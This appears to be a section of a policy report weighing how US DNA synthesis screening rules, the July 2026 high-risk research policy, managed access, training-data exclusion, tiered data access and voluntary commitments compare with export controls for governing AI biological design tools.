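On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified suppliers.

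NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how a supplier qualifies. The supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of genetic code) through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

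According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research training organisation, the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The new policy also penalises violations, which can end a researcher's funding immediately, bar them from federal money for up to five years, and count against their whole institution.

The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. The Chicago laboratory that fine-tuned a genome language model on one listed virus, for example, could still post the model without telling anyone. The policy affects the laboratory only when it buys DNA to test a design, and it affects people who download the model only if they receive federal funding and buy DNA for the same purpose.

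The policy's main weakness is its link to funding, since a terrorist group is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy would catch such a group only if the group's supplier chose to screen all its customers. NTI expects that some suppliers with both funded and private customers may do so, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*, welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT found some key terms vague and thought the 50-nucleotide threshold left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back older ones, but they do not have to. Drew Endy of Stanford saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted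 that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

Congress could close the largest gap with a law that covers every supplier. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that applies whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

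Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis has broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies have an interest in rules that put the burden on someone else, but leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed too. Their companies would bear much of the cost, though a universal rule would also protect them from competitors that skip the checks.

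American screening rules could also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that access to the American market could encourage worldwide screening without a multilateral agreement. This is an advantage over a new Australia Group entry, which any participant can block. American rules would not affect a foreign supplier with no American customers.

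Screening also has to recognise what AI tools produce. The repaired software in the Wittmann study still missed about 3% of redesigned toxins, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that list-based checks will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, watermarks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function, which could help DNA suppliers recognise where a sequence came from. NTI also describes a new metadata standard that would help suppliers understand what an AI-generated sequence is meant to do. Both ideas depend on cooperation, because a developer who runs a tool on a server can watermark every output, but a user with open weights has no obligation to do so.

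Screening should be a small burden for most researchers, because suppliers do it and ordinary orders should pass. University biosafety staff may be affected more, and Esvelt expects their workload to grow considerably. Because screening regulates the sale of molecules, it also avoids most of the free speech dispute over model weights.

### A research policy that leaves models alone

Another American policy would apply if the Chicago laboratory tried to turn one of its designs into a virus. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, ends federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. These ways include making the agent spread more easily or changing which hosts it can infect. An independent body must review research that could have such a result,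 and the review should normally take no more than 90 days.

The policy covers proposals to make or modify an agent, even if the design came from a computer. But it does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that can design new agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". An entity of concern is a country, institution or person that the government considers a security risk.

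The exception resembles an export control, because the same modelling project may be acceptable with one foreign partner and prohibited with another, but it has little bearing on open release. Under the policy, research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a listed country, or if a listed institution or person conducts it outside the United States. A project that releases a model publicly probably does not meet this definition just because a scientist at a listed institution downloads the model.

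The policy still creates work for model developers at universities. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, whoever funds it. The cost is unclear, partly because funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their own guidance. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has called for stricter controls on risky research, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

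Funding agencies could adapt this approach to design tools by making a safety test a condition of any grant for a specialised virus model. The condition would cover many American university developers without changing the public-domain exemption, but not companies that take no grants or developers in other countries that pay for their own research. If it restricted publication, the model could also lose the exemption for fundamental research and fall under the export rules.

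### Who would run managed access, and who would pay

Managed access is the closest substitute for an export licence, because under both, someone checks users before they get the tool. It can also cover people whom export law misses, since a developer can turn away a suspicious applicant in its own country. It does not help once the tool has been openly released.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access rules that depend on a tool's level of risk and gives guidance on deciding who is a legitimate user and verifying their identity. According to NTI's *AIxBio*, the framework drew on interviews with more than 20 experts in biosecurity, tool development and biological research.

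NTI's Jaime Yassif wants to apply managed access "in a targeted way to the most powerful models". That would spare most developers, but small specialised models can be among the most worrying, so risk levels would have to reflect what a tool can do rather than its size.

Several developers already set their own limits on access, including access to AlphaFold 3's weights and the data from the Wittmann study. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic did not make protein design generally available in its most capable model. The company had just announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets.

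CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is developing a larger managed-access scheme for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a planned platform of data and AI tools for responding to outbreaks. Restrictions will depend on how easily someone could misuse each dataset or tool. CEPI expects users around the world, including public health officials and vaccine makers, so the platform could show whether an international body can vet users more fairly than national licensing offices. The result would matter to countries that object to the Australia Group.

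For most tools, though, managed access is still a plan. In early 2026, NTI had not yet defined its risk levels in detail or built a platform to show how the system would work.

Money is a large part of the problem. A laboratory can post files on a public website for little or nothing, but managed access requires someone to check applications, run servers and keep records. A university group that spent $10,000 training a model may have no budget for this work, which a company can treat as a business expense.

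NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* argues that government funders such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health should support platforms to host AI biological design tools. A shared platform would spare small laboratories from judging strangers' applications for access. It would still have to deal with export rules, which can treat a gated tool more strictly than an openly released one.

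GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends another condition, biosafety certificates or assurances for users of AI models with high-risk biological abilities. This would help reduce accidents in laboratories that make what the models design. It fits less well with researchers who work only on computers and have no laboratory to certify, and it could exclude poorer institutions unless they got help to qualify.

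### Evo 2 and the most sensitive data

A developer can try to make a tool safer before releasing it openly. Evo 2's developers designed its training data to exclude the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, and then published the weights. Most biologists could still download and use the model without permission, although those developing vaccines against human viruses lost an ability they might have wanted.

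*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a post from a University of Virginia researcher, notes that Evo 2 and ESM3 both did worse on viral tasks when trained without viral data. Leaving out such data has worked only partly, because later researchers restored a modest amount of the missing ability.

Developers also have little help in deciding which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance identifies which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. If one developer leaves out a dataset that remains public, another can still use it.

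Two proposals from early 2026 would restrict some biological data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for such restrictions in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels". A dataset's level depends on how much it could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. The stricter controls would mainly affect new virology data, so most existing public databases could stay open.

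The proposals have some scientific backing. More than 100 researchers supported action to prevent the misuse of biological AI after a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. RAND's August 2026 report also recommends protecting sensitive datasets. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that large projects to produce data for curing diseases could be combined with tiered access, which would limit the data most open to misuse to legitimate scientists.

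Restricting access to training data could work better than controlling model weights when the data come from scarce measurements, because someone trying to reproduce a model cannot replace those measurements just by renting chips. The restriction would affect developers in Shanghai as much as those in Boston, and it would not require China to join the Australia Group. It would do little to stop a state that can make the measurements itself, and it would not affect tools already trained on the data.

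Data access controls could do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* raises this problem, although its author finds the case for both the data levels and NTI's framework compelling. In January 2020 scientists around the world needed information about a new virus within days, and many would not have been approved in advance. Whether controls would have delayed them depends on which data the rules restricted. Vaccine makers needed the virus's genome immediately, while large sets of measurements showing how mutations change a virus usually come later. A rule could allow rapid release in an outbreak, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak early enough to use it.

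The United States has no general system of tiered access to pathogen data. A bill in Congress, S. 4069, would instead direct NIST to help make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is compatible with tiered access, since better data standards could include labels for sensitive data, but a programme that only made data easier to use could increase the risk.

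Restricting access to data can create the same legal problem as gating a model. A laboratory that shares unpublished measurements of a listed virus only with vetted virologists could need an export licence to share them with some foreign virologists. A government that wants scientists to restrict such data would need to fix this problem first.

### What protein designers have promised

In 2024 protein designers published a community statement on the responsible development of AI for biological design. Signatories promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. CEPI is using the statement as a basis for its platform's biosecurity practices.

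Voluntary commitments are easy to make and can apply across borders without a treaty, but they bind only people who choose to sign, and nobody can fine a signatory for breaking one. They also do not prevent open release. Epoch AI found few documented safeguards in its survey, which is some reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough.

Voluntary practices can still become law. DNA suppliers developed shared screening standards long before the White House required certified screening for federally funded buyers, and the designers' promise about DNA purchases is now nearly a requirement for American grant holders. A similar promise to test specialised virus models before release could give governments practical experience before they write a rule.

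### Preparing for an attack

Vaccines, disease monitoring and prepared hospitals help whichever tool an attacker used, and also in natural outbreaks. According to 王, Gronvall calls DNA screening only one measure among many and wants more spending on such preparation. RAND's report presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since attackers may have less reason to use a weapon that will do limited damage.

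*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes a similar idea central (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). It treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate parts of prevention and makes recommendations on each, as well as on DNA screening and laboratory regulation. Data and tools take up about four pages each, compared with about 19 on general-purpose AI models and almost 90 on detection, attribution, response and resilience together. Page counts are a crude measure of priorities, but they suggest that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues see tool governance as a small part of a much larger defence. The report's appendix of legislative proposals suggests that they expect some of the work to require new laws.

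But preparation is expensive, and some of it takes years. It also reduces the harm from an attack but does not prevent one, so it is a weak argument for letting an especially dangerous tool spread.

### Where export law would still be needed

Universal screening of DNA orders could replace an export control on models as a defense against attackers who have to buy DNA. With screening in place, the control would add only modest protection, and it would burden people who never order anything dangerous. Screening is much weaker against a state that makes its own DNA. Export controls can help against such a state, but the useful ones cover DNA synthesizers and their software, which the Australia Group already lists.

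Managed access and data limits could also replace an export control when developers are willing to use them. A university that keeps a virus model on a secure public platform does not need a licence requirement to make it act carefully. Export officials could instead help by making it easier to admit vetted foreign users.

The remaining problem is a developer that intends to post a dangerous model and refuses to limit access. Grant conditions could restrain a developer that depends on public money. To restrain a company or a privately funded laboratory, a government would need a law that applies before release. Export law could require developers to give notice and wait a short time before releasing a model, but so could a domestic law on dangerous models, which would also cover downloads within the country. The argument for export law is mainly practical, because the lists and licensing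 offices already exist.

All these approaches need a better way to identify dangerous tools. CSIS recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones. The results could help hosting platforms set access rules or funders decide which grants need conditions. They could also show whether any tools are dangerous enough to justify export controls.

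| Measure | Whom it reaches | Does it work after open release? | Cost to researchers | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on open releases | Developers in countries that adopt it | Very little | A wait before posting, and possible refusal | No, for AI design models |
| DNA synthesis screening | Buyers of DNA, whichever tool they used; US policy binds only those with federal life sciences funding | Yes | Small for most, with more work for biosafety staff | Partly; full effect in October 2027 |
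| July 2026 US research policy | Mainly federally funded researchers who make or modify dangerous agents | Yes, once someone tries to make a design | Unclear until agencies issue guidance | Issued; guidance due in January 2027 |
| Managed access | All users of a participating developer's tool | No | Applications for users; vetting and hosting for developers | Only in separate schemes |
| Leaving data out of training | All users of that tool | Partly | Legitimate users lose some abilities | By choice, as with Evo 2 |
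| Tiered access to sensitive data | Anyone who wants to train a model on the data | Only for tools not yet trained | Applications, and possible delays in an outbreak | No general US system |
| Voluntary commitments | People who sign and keep them | Partly, through promises about buying DNA | Small | Since 2024, without legal penalties |
| Preparedness | Any attacker, and natural outbreaks | Yes | Little, but expensive for governments | Partly |
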